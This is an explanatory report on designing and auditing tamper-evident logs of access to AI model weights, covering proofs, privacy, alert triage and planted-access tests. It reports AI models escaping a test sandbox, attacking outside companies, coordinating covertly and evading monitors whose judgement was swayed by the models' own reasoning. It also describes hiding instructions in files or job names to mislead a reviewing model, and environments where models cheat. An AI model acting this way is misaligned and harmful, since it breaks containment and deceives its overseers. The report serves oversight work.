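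Each question has four possible answers, so an answer reveals at most 2 bits and a session of 40 questions at most 80. Rowstron rightly says that this is far too little to reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit key, but it is enough to identify people. Thirteen true-or-false questions that each halve the list of suspects can single out one employee among 5,000, so 40 questions could identify three. The limit also applies to each session separately, so a reader could learn more by asking for more sessions.

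The company being audited might try to manipulate the language model by hiding instructions in the files. Rowstron's system doesn't prevent this, but it keeps a signed hash chain of everything the model read, so investigators could find the instructions later. Ben could try the same thing by putting instructions in a job's name. Most questions about an access log need only counting and matching. An ordinary database program is safer for these because it wouldn't follow such instructions.

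### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For an access log, the statement might be "every export had two approvers". The company would prove that, for each export, the log contains two earlier approvals of the same request by different people, without revealing the names or the models.

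American courts have a similar problem with secret surveillance orders. The public can't see the orders, but wants to know that the police request only what a judge has approved. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) proposes that judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they do. The police can then prove that the account named in a request matches one that a judge approved. To hide which judge approved it and when, they can prove only that it matches one of 1,000 approvals.

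Newer systems cover other parts of the task. *Prezta*, by Wei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), proves that an access request satisfied a written policy, and *VeilAudit* (2025) supports private audits of blockchain activity.

| System | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues, one match among 1,000 | Up to a couple of minutes | About a third of a second |
| *VeilAudit* | About 1 second | Tens of milliseconds |
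| Wei and colleagues, one access decision | About 28 seconds | Tens of milliseconds |

These systems prove different things on different machines, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much computation they need. Wei and colleagues cut their proving time from about 20 minutes and think 7 seconds is possible. They use the proofs for reliability, not secrecy, and leave hiding requests to future work. At 28 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 exports would take one desktop computer almost eight hours, which is acceptable for a monthly report.

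The word "every" makes the statement harder to prove, because the proof must cover the whole log to show that the company hasn't left out an export. *VerfGraph* (2026) does this for databases. The owner publishes a commitment to the whole database before anyone asks a question, then proves that each answer follows from the committed data. The question, the answer and the database's maximum dimensions are public. The proof takes less computation if the company keeps exports in a small, separate log.

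Some proof systems also use secret random numbers in their setup, and anyone who keeps those numbers can prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues therefore want several institutions to generate the numbers jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this. An AI company should include an outside reviewer in the setup or, like Wei and colleagues, choose a system that needs no such secret.

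Frankle and colleagues also tested secure multiparty computation, which lets many parties add up private figures without showing them to each other. A simple sum across 400 simulated judges took just under 75 seconds. AI companies could use the same method to publish an industry total of unapproved reads without any company disclosing its own.

No proof can show that the log matches what happened, as Frankle and colleagues acknowledge.

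### Employees' privacy and the right to deletion

An access log is also a detailed record of people at work. It shows when an employee starts in the morning, how often she works at weekends and whose requests she approves. Management could use it to rank staff or to find out who has been talking to a journalist. A company that wants staff to cooperate honestly with logging should forbid such uses and record all searches of the log, including those by managers.

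The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers these entries if someone can connect them to a person, even when they use pseudonyms. A company may keep them for a legitimate purpose such as security, but it must collect no more than it needs and delete what it no longer needs. Staff can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, for its deletion. German works councils have a say before an employer introduces a system that can monitor staff. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has given employees of larger companies similar rights since 2023, with exceptions for security.

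Commitments let a company delete names even though the log is append-only. Messeri listed deletion as an unsolved problem for Certificate Transparency. The tree contains only the commitment, while the name and salt are stored separately. When a name is due for deletion, the company and the custodian delete the name and salt. The commitment stays in the tree, so the root and every old proof remain valid, but nobody can tell whose name was used to make it.

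In 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data-protection authority wrote that making data inaccessible in this way comes close to erasing it. It did not call the two equivalent, so a company should take legal advice before relying on the guidance. Deleting a salt is not enough if the salts are computed from a single key, because anyone with the key can recompute the deleted one. With a new key each month, the company could delete a month's names by destroying that month's key.

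It is harder to decide how long to keep the names. Schulte's theft went undetected for almost a year, and Hanssen's spying for more than twenty. Deleting names after six months protects staff privacy, but the company may then be unable to identify a thief. Several years seems reasonable for exports and manual copies, while the company could delete names from records of routine reads much sooner. An employee might also ask for deletion just after leaving. The GDPR lets a company refuse when it needs the data for legal claims, and no single manager should be able to approve such a request.

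### Showing different amounts to different readers

Reviewers have good reason to distrust redaction, because the important detail is often one that nobody expected to matter. Hanssen's searches for his own name would have looked like ordinary work if the log had shown a pseudonym instead of his username and a cryptographic commitment instead of the search term. The party that redacts may also have an interest in the result, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

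Security staff can argue equally well that a complete log would help thieves find their targets. The Certificate Transparency searches show that curious strangers will find whatever a log reveals.

Tiered views can satisfy part of both concerns. Each reader sees a different amount of the same entry and can check it against the same root. Ben's copy might look like this:

| Field | Witness | Regular reviewer | Reviewer who has opened the entry |
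|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hidden | Person 418 | Ben |
| Model | Hidden | Unreleased model C | The codename and root hash |
| Amount | Hidden | The whole model | 1 terabyte |
| Time | Hidden | Monday, between 14:00 and 15:00 | 14:00 to 14:33 |
| Destination | Hidden | Outside the approved machines | Portable drive, with its serial number |
| Approval | Hidden | Given beforehand by someone else | Carla, at 13:40 |

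The logging system should commit to both the vague and the exact values when it writes the entry. Otherwise the company could later describe the portable drive as an approved machine. The reviewer can then open some entries at random and check that the two versions agree.

In this example, the regular reviewer already has reason to worry because person 418 moved a whole unreleased model outside the approved machines. The reviewer can ask the custodian to open that entry without opening everyone else's. A monthly limit on openings would reassure the security team, but it shouldn't apply during an investigation. If the company objects to an opening, the log should also record the objection and the reason for it.

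Even with pseudonyms in the log, a reviewer who knows that Ben was away in August may work out from the gap in the entries that he is person 418. A reviewer who sees only pseudonyms also can't notice that an employee is checking on an investigation into himself. At least one person outside management should therefore be able to read the full log, and the company should protect that person's access as carefully as it protects the weights.

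## Turning millions of entries into something a board can review

Machines make nearly all reads of model weights, so even someone with permission to read the full log can't get through much of it. A serving job that loads 200 files onto each of 50 machines makes 10,000 reads before it answers any customers. A director may have twenty minutes a quarter for the subject, so somebody has to decide what to leave out, and that person largely controls what the board learns.

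### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company logs ten million events a day and checks them with a detector that wrongly flags one innocent event in a thousand. The detector would raise about 10,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 104 people working full time.

Suppose also that one of the day's events is a theft, and that the detector has a 90% chance of flagging it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that any one alert is real:

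*P(theft | alert) = P(alert | theft) × P(theft) / P(alert)*

The chance that a random event is the theft is one in ten million, so the numerator is 0.9 × 0.0000001. The denominator is the chance that a random event raises an alert for any reason, which is almost exactly 0.001. The result is 0.00009, so about one alert in 11,000 is real. If a theft happens once a year instead of every day, about one alert in four million is real.

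Catching every theft would raise the chance that an alert is real only from one in 11,000 to one in 10,000, while cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would raise it to about one in 110. A small team could handle the alerts that remained.

Detectors in daily use have the same problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds, giving a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. The method has still exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's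 other methods had missed, and the scores help staff decide what to read first.

### Alert fatigue

People who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss real ones. In 2013, security software at the US retailer Target detected malware that thieves were using to steal some 40 million payment-card numbers. Target's staff reviewed the alerts and decided they needed no immediate follow-up. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety warnings on their computers. Many of those warnings were probably unimportant.

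Rarity itself also makes people worse at searching. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Log entries that record the theft of a checkpoint would be far rarer than one in a hundred.

Anthropic has had a related problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. Automated monitors flag environments in which a model can cheat, and a person decides what to do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.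 It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating and broken tasks.

Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags even though problems were common. Anthropic doesn't blame fatigue, but someone looking for a single theft among thousands of alerts would be under more pressure to make the same mistake. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. An access log should record each dismissal as its own entry, with the reviewer's name and reason, and a second person should check a share of the dismissals.

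### From ten million events to thirty investigations

A company can avoid most false alarms by removing ordinary work before anyone looks for suspicious events. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The system groups the day's ten million events into 40,000 jobs. All 10,000 reads by the serving job become one line, with the totals kept.
2. It compares each job with a list of approved purposes. An approved purpose names an account, a model, a version of the code, a set of machines, a maximum amount of data and an end date. A job has to fit all of them.
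3. It sets aside the 39,400 jobs that match, but doesn't delete them.
4. It ranks the other 600 by how much of a model they touched, how secret the model is, where the data went and whether a person typed the commands. Exports, emergency overrides and changes to logging always go to the top, even when they have approval.
5. Investigators look into the first 30. At an hour each, this takes four people. About once a week they can't explain a job, and they open a formal investigation.
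6. Each quarter, the company reports the totals and the open investigations to the board.

If Ben copies a checkpoint to a portable drive without approval, his copy is now among 600 jobs instead of ten million events, and the ranking should put it near the top. This improvement comes from knowing what the company's machines are supposed to be doing and doesn't require a sophisticated detector.

Each step can also hide a theft.

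| Step | What the company may miss | Who should approve the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | One odd read inside a large job; a theft spread over many jobs | Internal audit |
| Matching | Theft by an approved program, or under an approval that is too broad | Someone outside the team that asked for the approval |
| Ranking | The 570 jobs that nobody looks at | The security team and an outside reviewer |
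| Investigating | A theft with a good excuse | Someone who doesn't report to the people under investigation |
| Reporting | Names, times and reasons | The board |

To catch slow thefts, the company also has to add up the share of each model that each account has read over the past three months. Anthropic has learned this from attacks on its customers through stolen accounts and keys. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to rud.is.

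Matching rules deserve the most scrutiny, because one broad approval can hide thousands of jobs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses AI companies' public documents to reconstruct how a typical company controls its internal coding agents. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in some detail, but don't specify who writes the policies that these controls enforce. They also identify someone who can widen a model's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it.

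The same could easily happen with a list of approved purposes. Engineers ask for additions because their jobs fail without them, but have little reason to ask for removals because old approvals don't stop anyone's work. Each rule therefore needs an owner, an end date and log entries, just as an exemption from logging does. The company should also keep old versions of the rules so that a reviewer can reapply August's rules to August's events.

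This kind of review is too slow to stop a theft in progress. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for agents that act quickly. In that time, a connection of 5 billion bits per second could send out a whole 1-terabyte model, so the company still needs limits and alarms that work immediately.

### What should reach the directors

Directors need a few figures they can compare from one quarter to the next. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies, suggests indicators of insider risk that include the number of people at each level of access, monitoring and logging, and records of security violations. The guide recommends sending these to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing them could help a malicious insider. California and New York require reports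 on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so a company could prepare the figures for its board and for these reports together.

The best figure to start with is probably the number of people with standing access, meaning those who can open weights without asking each time. Anthropic has said it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Its announcement doesn't give the numbers before and after the reduction, which a director should have.

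Here is a one-page report for an imaginary company. All the figures are invented.

| Access to model weights, July to September | This quarter | Last quarter | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events logged | 920 million | 870 million | Six of seven witnesses signed the final tree head |
| People with standing access | 23 | 31 | 2 added, 10 removed |
| Machine accounts with standing access | 140 | 155 | 12 added, 27 removed; 3 have no named owner |
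| Exports outside approved machines | 4 | 2 | One began before its approval |
| Emergency overrides | 6 | 3 | Staff reviewed five within two days, and one after nine |
| Jobs matching no approved purpose | 55,200 | 61,000 | Staff investigated 2,760 |
| Changes to matching rules | 14 | 5 | Internal audit approved 13 |
| Changes to logging | 9 | 7 | Two exemptions remain, both with end dates |
| Formal investigations still open | 5 | 6 | 13 opened, 14 closed |
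| Investigations open for over 30 days | 3 | 1 | The oldest, at 74 days, concerns an administrator |

A director who reads only this page can ask why an export began without approval, who changed a matching rule on their own, and why an investigation into an administrator has taken 74 days. The fall in unmatched jobs may be good news, but it may also have happened because the company added fourteen rules, so directors should read the two rows together.

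The report should include the log's size and root at the end of the quarter, so that directors can trace the report's figures to log entries. For the four exports, the custodian supplies four entries, each with an inclusion proof of about 30 hashes. The number of people with standing access is last quarter's 31, plus two grants, minus ten removals, and each of these changes has its own entry. An investigation is overdue if the log records that it opened more than 30 days ago and has no entry for its closing.

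Inclusion proofs can't show that there was no fifth export. Crosby and Wallach's design for tree-shaped logs offers a way to do this, by storing totals in the tree alongside the hashes. Each entry has a count of 1 if it is an export and 0 if it isn't, and each pair of values combines as follows:

*count = left count + right count*

*hash = H(left hash, left count, right hash, right count)*

In a log of four entries where only entry 2 is an export, the count is 0 above entries 0 and 1, 1 above entries 2 and 3, and 1 at the root. Nobody can later change a count without changing the root. If a root has a count of 4, a director who follows four exports up to it can see that every other branch has a recorded count of 0. The custodian, who holds all the entries, has to check that the company recorded those zeros correctly.

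The number of unmatched jobs takes more work to verify, because it depends on the matching rules as well as the entries. The log should contain a hash of each version of the rules, and the custodian should rerun the matching for a few days that an outsider chooses. If the custodian counts 640 unmatched jobs on a day for which the company reported 600, somebody has to explain the difference of 40.

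### AI models that read the records

AI companies already use models to review records too numerous for people to read. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports one researcher's view that AI agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

Anthropic's internal monitors check transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. According to rud.is's account of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), they check every long reasoning output from common agent programs, 5% of other reasoning outputs that involve tools, and 0.02% of all remaining traffic, though this last rate is applied inconsistently. A second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

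Reviewers can realistically read fifty cases a week with care, but the value of their review depends on how the earlier stages choose those cases. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

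In 2026 Anthropic carried out one of the largest known reviews of AI records, after a failure at OpenAI. On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. They had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The models were outside the test environment for several days before OpenAI realised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack on an unauthorised message board.

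Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration error at Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

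- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

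The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed them either. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews only after tests ended, and on only a sample of the transcripts.

The first search was also incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a group of runs with internet access. Staff came across that group in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

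Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter kept the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude read those, which would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work at a minute each. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. Anthropic could find them because it had kept the transcripts and because internet access leaves traces that a simple search can detect. That result is reassuring about similar incidents, but it can't rule out misconduct that leaves different traces. Finding the four known incidents again is also a fairly easy test, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

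Members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. In a second letter, signed only by him, Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He asked whether the three incidents disclosed so far were the only ones, whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, whether the company had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. He also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

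A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, so the question about further cases was justified. Anthropic also published the transcript of the malicious-package incident and gave METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. Casar asked who was reading the network logs, and any director could ask the same about logs of access to weights.

Casar's letter also cited a missed warning at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May, but nobody escalated it. A board report that counts only formal investigations would have left this out, so staff need a way to record a concern before they know how serious it is.

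The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that never reads its access log may therefore have nothing to report. The board should set a deadline for reviewing each period's events, and the quarterly report should list any period the company hasn't finished reviewing.

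### When a company's own model screens the record

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether its usual monitoring would have caught the first three. An offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%.

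Anthropic samples some internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%, so a monitor that flags 1% of the actions it reads would flag one in 50,000 of all actions in that traffic. Reading more of the traffic would help, but in this case Anthropic could have flagged fifty times as many actions just by hiding the model's explanation from the monitor.

The result was the opposite for the internal research model. The monitor flagged that incident, but probably only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. Removing the reasoning would have removed that evidence. The sensible approach is to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either run raises an alert.

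Job names and stated purposes in an access log can persuade a language model reviewing it, just as another model's written reasoning can. If Ben calls his copy "routine disaster-recovery backup", the reviewing model may well accept that. A first pass should therefore use only what the company's own systems measured, such as the account, the amount of data and the destination.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in its first account. In July it relied on what its models had written to claim that they had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence.

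The company has good reasons to screen the log with its own model. It is usually the most capable model available, it can run inside the company's network, and Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to improve as models do. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. But some log entries will record the actions of agents running the same model, and the reviewer may share those agents' blind spots. Management could also instruct the screening model to ignore a whole class of events.

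Ordinary programs can match jobs to approved purposes. Where judgement helps, the custodian could run a model from another developer. An openly available model would be weaker, but the custodian could run it on its own machines without sending the log to a competitor. The two models don't have to agree, because their disagreements give investigators a short list to read.

People should also read some entries at random, including from the 39,400 jobs a day that the rules set aside. Reading ten of these jobs a day covers 920 of about 3.6 million a quarter, so the chance of finding a single theft this way is about one in 4,000. But if a bad rule wrongly approves 1% of jobs, readers should find about nine examples a quarter. An outsider should pick the entries, and the readers should see the original records instead of a model's summary.

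## Testing a log before relying on it

A director who reads a quarterly report on access to weights has to decide whether to believe the log behind it. An outside reviewer can test the log, but only against a definite claim. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim until someone has specified the policy, the period and acts it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The log contains every read of an unreleased checkpoint from July to September" is a better start than "We keep a complete log," which is too vague to test.

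Zhao allows three verdicts. A single confirmed read that isn't in the log contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the reviewer needs evidence covering every read. If a record that would settle it is missing, the claim is undecidable, and the reviewer says which record. A first test will probably end this way, but the company still learns what to record next time.

The reviewer could then work through five steps.

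| Step | What the reviewer does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Looks for every store that holds weights | Each one sends its events to the log | Any copy is outside the log's reach |
| 2. Integrity | Recomputes the roots from a full copy of the log | Every root matches its signed tree head | Any root differs |
| 3. Consistency | Checks proofs between dated tree heads and compares them with the witnesses' own records | Each later log extends the earlier one, and everyone has the same root for the same size | A proof fails, or two signed roots exist for one size |
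| 4. Comparison | Matches the log with records that other people keep | Every event has a counterpart, or an explanation that a third record confirms | An access took place but isn't in the log |
| 5. Planted accesses | Looks for accesses that authorised people made in secret | All of them appear, with the right details | Any are missing or wrong |

If step 2 or 3 fails, the reviewer should stop the test, save the evidence and report the failure directly to the board. Such a failure suggests that someone has altered the log or kept two versions.

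### Finding every copy of the weights

The inventory comes first because the other four steps can all pass even when an unknown copy is exposed. For example, if an engineer left an unencrypted checkpoint on an old research cluster, a thief could take it without a key release or a log entry.

Brundage and colleagues call a related mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. An AI company has many checkpoints, internal research models and versions for particular customers. It may also have sent custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls, where it might have no right to install logging.

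The reviewer can start with the company's own register and then look for copies that aren't on it, using:

- bills from every cloud provider, which may include accounts the security team has forgotten
- the scheduler's list of machines that have run each model, since a machine can't run a model without its weights
- backups, drive snapshots and the local disks of serving machines
- contracts with customers, contractors and evaluators who have received weights
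- a scan of all storage for weight files, and for very large files with no owner.

The company's staff can run the scan while the reviewer watches, so the reviewer sees file names, sizes and hashes but not the weights. An encrypted checkpoint looks like random data, so searching for the usual file headers will miss it. Size alone is little help either, because a 1-terabyte model takes up only 0.0025% of a 40-petabyte storage system. To test the scan, the reviewer can have someone hide a few harmless files of the right size and count how many it finds. The scan can't detect copies on disconnected drives, such as one kept at an employee's home.

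### Recomputing the log

Checking integrity is the easiest step. The reviewer gets a full copy of the log from the custodian and recomputes the root for every signed tree head in the period. At 512 bytes each, the 920 million events in the hypothetical quarterly report come to about 471 gigabytes, which a machine can read in about eight minutes at 1 gigabyte per second.

The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues includes a program that reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. The count matters because a program that stopped after ten entries could report no errors even if later ones had been altered. The reviewer should also change one entry in a copy of the log and confirm that the program reports the mismatch.

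To check the log's consistency, the reviewer should ask the witnesses directly for the tree heads they signed, because the company could withhold any that conflict with its log.

A false log can pass all these checks. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) caused a program that runs AI agents to write false records of its own work. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and its hash chain verified on all 28. More careful reading didn't solve the problem, since the best AI reader noticed only about half of the alterations in another set of records.

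Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the program and the model. Matching records against it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They also found faults that nobody had planted. One widely used program had dropped some of the model's actions from its records in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those records showed a gap.

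Zhao gives a short proof that the second record is necessary. A log of two authorised reads looks the same whether those were the only reads or someone made a third and left it out.

### Matching the log with other records

For access to weights, the second record can come from several places. Over the same period, the reviewer checks that:

- each key release leads to a storage read by the same account
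- each read belongs to a scheduled job or a named session
- each job that loaded a model has a read
- the bytes that left storage add up to the total in the log
- anyone who used a machine by hand in the data centre had also entered the building.

The reviewer should match the log and the other records in both directions. The reviewer checks the other records against the log to find acts that the log omits, then checks the log against those records to find entries for acts that may never have happened or that somebody else carried out. If the log shows Ben plugging a drive into a machine on a day when the door system has no record of him, someone else may have used his account, or he may have followed a colleague through the door.

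The records also need to reach the reviewer by separate routes. From 2 to 19 September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's log-collection software lost some of its customers' security records, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the loss affected several products, including Entra, which manages logins, and Defender for Cloud. If a company compares two records that pass through the same collector, both could have the same gap and still match.

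### Three missing reads

Suppose the key service issued the key to one unreleased checkpoint 1,204 times in a week, but the log contains only 1,201 reads. The reviewer matches each issued key to a logged read by account, machine and time, because a duplicate log entry could hide a fourth missing read if the reviewer only compared totals. Here, the matching leaves three issued keys without a logged read.

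| Explanation | Innocent or serious? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashed after receiving the key | Innocent | A job that failed within seconds, with no data sent to it |
| The program asked for the key twice | Innocent | Two releases to one job, seconds apart, and one read |
| The read came just after the week ended, or the clocks disagree | Innocent | A matching read just past midnight; the clock records |
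| The storage system lost the entry or delivered it late | Innocent | The entry turns up later, or other accounts lost entries at the same time |
| Someone used the key on a copy kept elsewhere | Serious | No matching job; traffic from a backup or an unlisted store |
| Someone read the file by a route that isn't logged | Serious | A large transfer to that machine with no entry to explain it |
| Someone deleted the entry before it reached the custodian | Serious | Only one person's entries are missing; a recent change to the logging |

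AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns customers of Amazon's cloud storage that a log entry may arrive late, twice or never, and that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". For about an hour after a customer changes the logging settings, the log may miss some requests. The customer's usage reports may include requests that the log lacks, so it is worth comparing the two. A company that relies on this log alone can't show that it recorded every read.

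Amazon's CloudTrail delivers records of reads every five minutes, while S3 server access logs arrive within a few hours. AWS notes that CloudTrail omits requests made with invalid credentials, so a reviewer who compares the two logs without knowing this would find mismatches that aren't signs of tampering.

A setting that saves money can make the comparison unreliable. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes an option that lets the storage system reuse key material for a limited time, so it contacts the key service less often. The key service's log then has fewer entries, and each one identifies a whole storage area instead of a file. According to AWS, the log still gets at least one entry for each requester. With this option on, 50,000 legitimate reads could produce only 1,204 key releases. A company should leave it off for weights, because the reviewer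 could tell who had access but not which checkpoint they read.

Suppose two of the three releases went to jobs that crashed. The third went to an administrator in a manual session, and no other record covers it. The claim is then undecidable under Zhao's rules. Because a thief needs only one release, the reviewer should report this one separately, even though the other 1,203 of the 1,204 releases are explained.

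### Planting accesses for the reviewer to find

Comparison can't find an access that left no trace anywhere. For that, the reviewer needs to know about some accesses in advance.

The reviewer draws up a random list of test accesses, specifying the account, checkpoint, route and time for each. Before the first access, the reviewer gives the custodian a commitment to the list, so nobody can later remove an access that the log missed. A few authorised people then carry out the accesses as part of their normal work, reading the weights into memory on an approved machine and then discarding them. The logging team isn't told. The participants carry written permission, and one senior person outside the logging team knows enough about the test to call off an investigation. After the log's normal delay, the reviewer looks for each access in the custodian's copy.

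Google already does something similar with the public logs of website certificates. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google tests logs at random and asks operators to accept a special root certificate so that it can monitor their delays. But an operator can recognise anything that depends on this certificate and could take extra care with it, so planted accesses to model weights have to look like ordinary ones.

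Planting test entries also gives the tester independent evidence. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, found entries in a certificate log whose timestamps suggested that the operator had missed its deadline for adding them. This broke the rules only if the operator had already promised to include them, and the operator said it hadn't sent anyone such a promise. A tester who had submitted those certificates would have known whether it had sent one.

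The arithmetic is simple. If a share *p* of accesses goes unrecorded at random, the chance that all *n* planted accesses appear in the log is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate of missing entries that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

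| Planted accesses found | Share of such accesses that may still go unrecorded |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 60 of 60 | Up to 4.9% |
| 300 of 300 | Up to 1.0% |
| 3,000 of 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

If a log were missing 4.9% of accesses, a reviewer would have only a 5% chance of finding all sixty planted accesses in it. Finding all sixty therefore gives an upper limit on the share of accesses that are missing, not an estimate of that share. Even a limit of 1% would allow for 12 unrecorded reads among 1,204, so planted accesses can't show that a log contains every read.

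These limits apply only to the kinds of access that the reviewer sampled. If all 300 accesses were ordinary reads from the main store, the reviewer would learn nothing about Ben's backup tool, which writes no entries. If 290 were ordinary reads and ten were restores from backup, the limit for restores would be 26%. To get the limit below 5% for each of six routes, the reviewer needs 60 accesses on each, or 360 in total.

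Many logging faults affect every access by a certain route or account, as did the flag that switched off Anthropic's logging on its contractor platforms. One planted access by the affected route or account is enough to expose such a fault, so the reviewer should try every route and every kind of exemption once before repeating any. The test is also poor at detecting deliberate deletion, since a thief who removes entries will remove their own and leave the planted ones alone.

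### Which assurance level the tests could support

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give.

- AAL-1 usually takes a few weeks. The auditor examines one system and mostly takes the company's word for the rest.
- AAL-2 takes months. The auditor interviews staff, sees samples of training and testing logs, and relies mainly on direct evidence.
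- AAL-3 lasts for years. The auditor can examine any system, and the logs come with cryptographic evidence of their origin.
- AAL-4 is continuous and meant to catch deliberate deception. It calls for tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams.

One run of the five steps could support an AAL-2 conclusion about access to weights. It can't support a higher level because the reviewer still depends on the company's help to find the stores and collect the records. A reviewer who could search any system and repeated the tests for years could support AAL-3, but would still fall well short of AAL-4, which requires conclusions that hold even if the company tampers with the monitoring itself.

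The reviewer needs the full log and the original records from the key service, storage, scheduler, network and doors. The reviewer also needs a few staff members to plant accesses. None of this requires access to the weights, but it is much more than the log samples that AAL-2 normally provides. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, though testing one log would be only a small part of that.

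By one estimate, AAL-4 might be feasible by late 2027 if companies invest heavily. That timeline seems reasonable for tamper-evident logs of everything a company does. A log of access to weights is a much smaller project, and companies don't need to wait for the rest of AAL-4 before building one.

No AI company appears to have published a comparable test. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance consists mostly of model evaluations and general security certificates. An auditor may well check some logging before issuing a certificate, but a director can't learn from the certificate how many planted accesses the auditor found. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring came closer, though it tested whether the monitors noticed bad behaviour, not whether an access log was complete.

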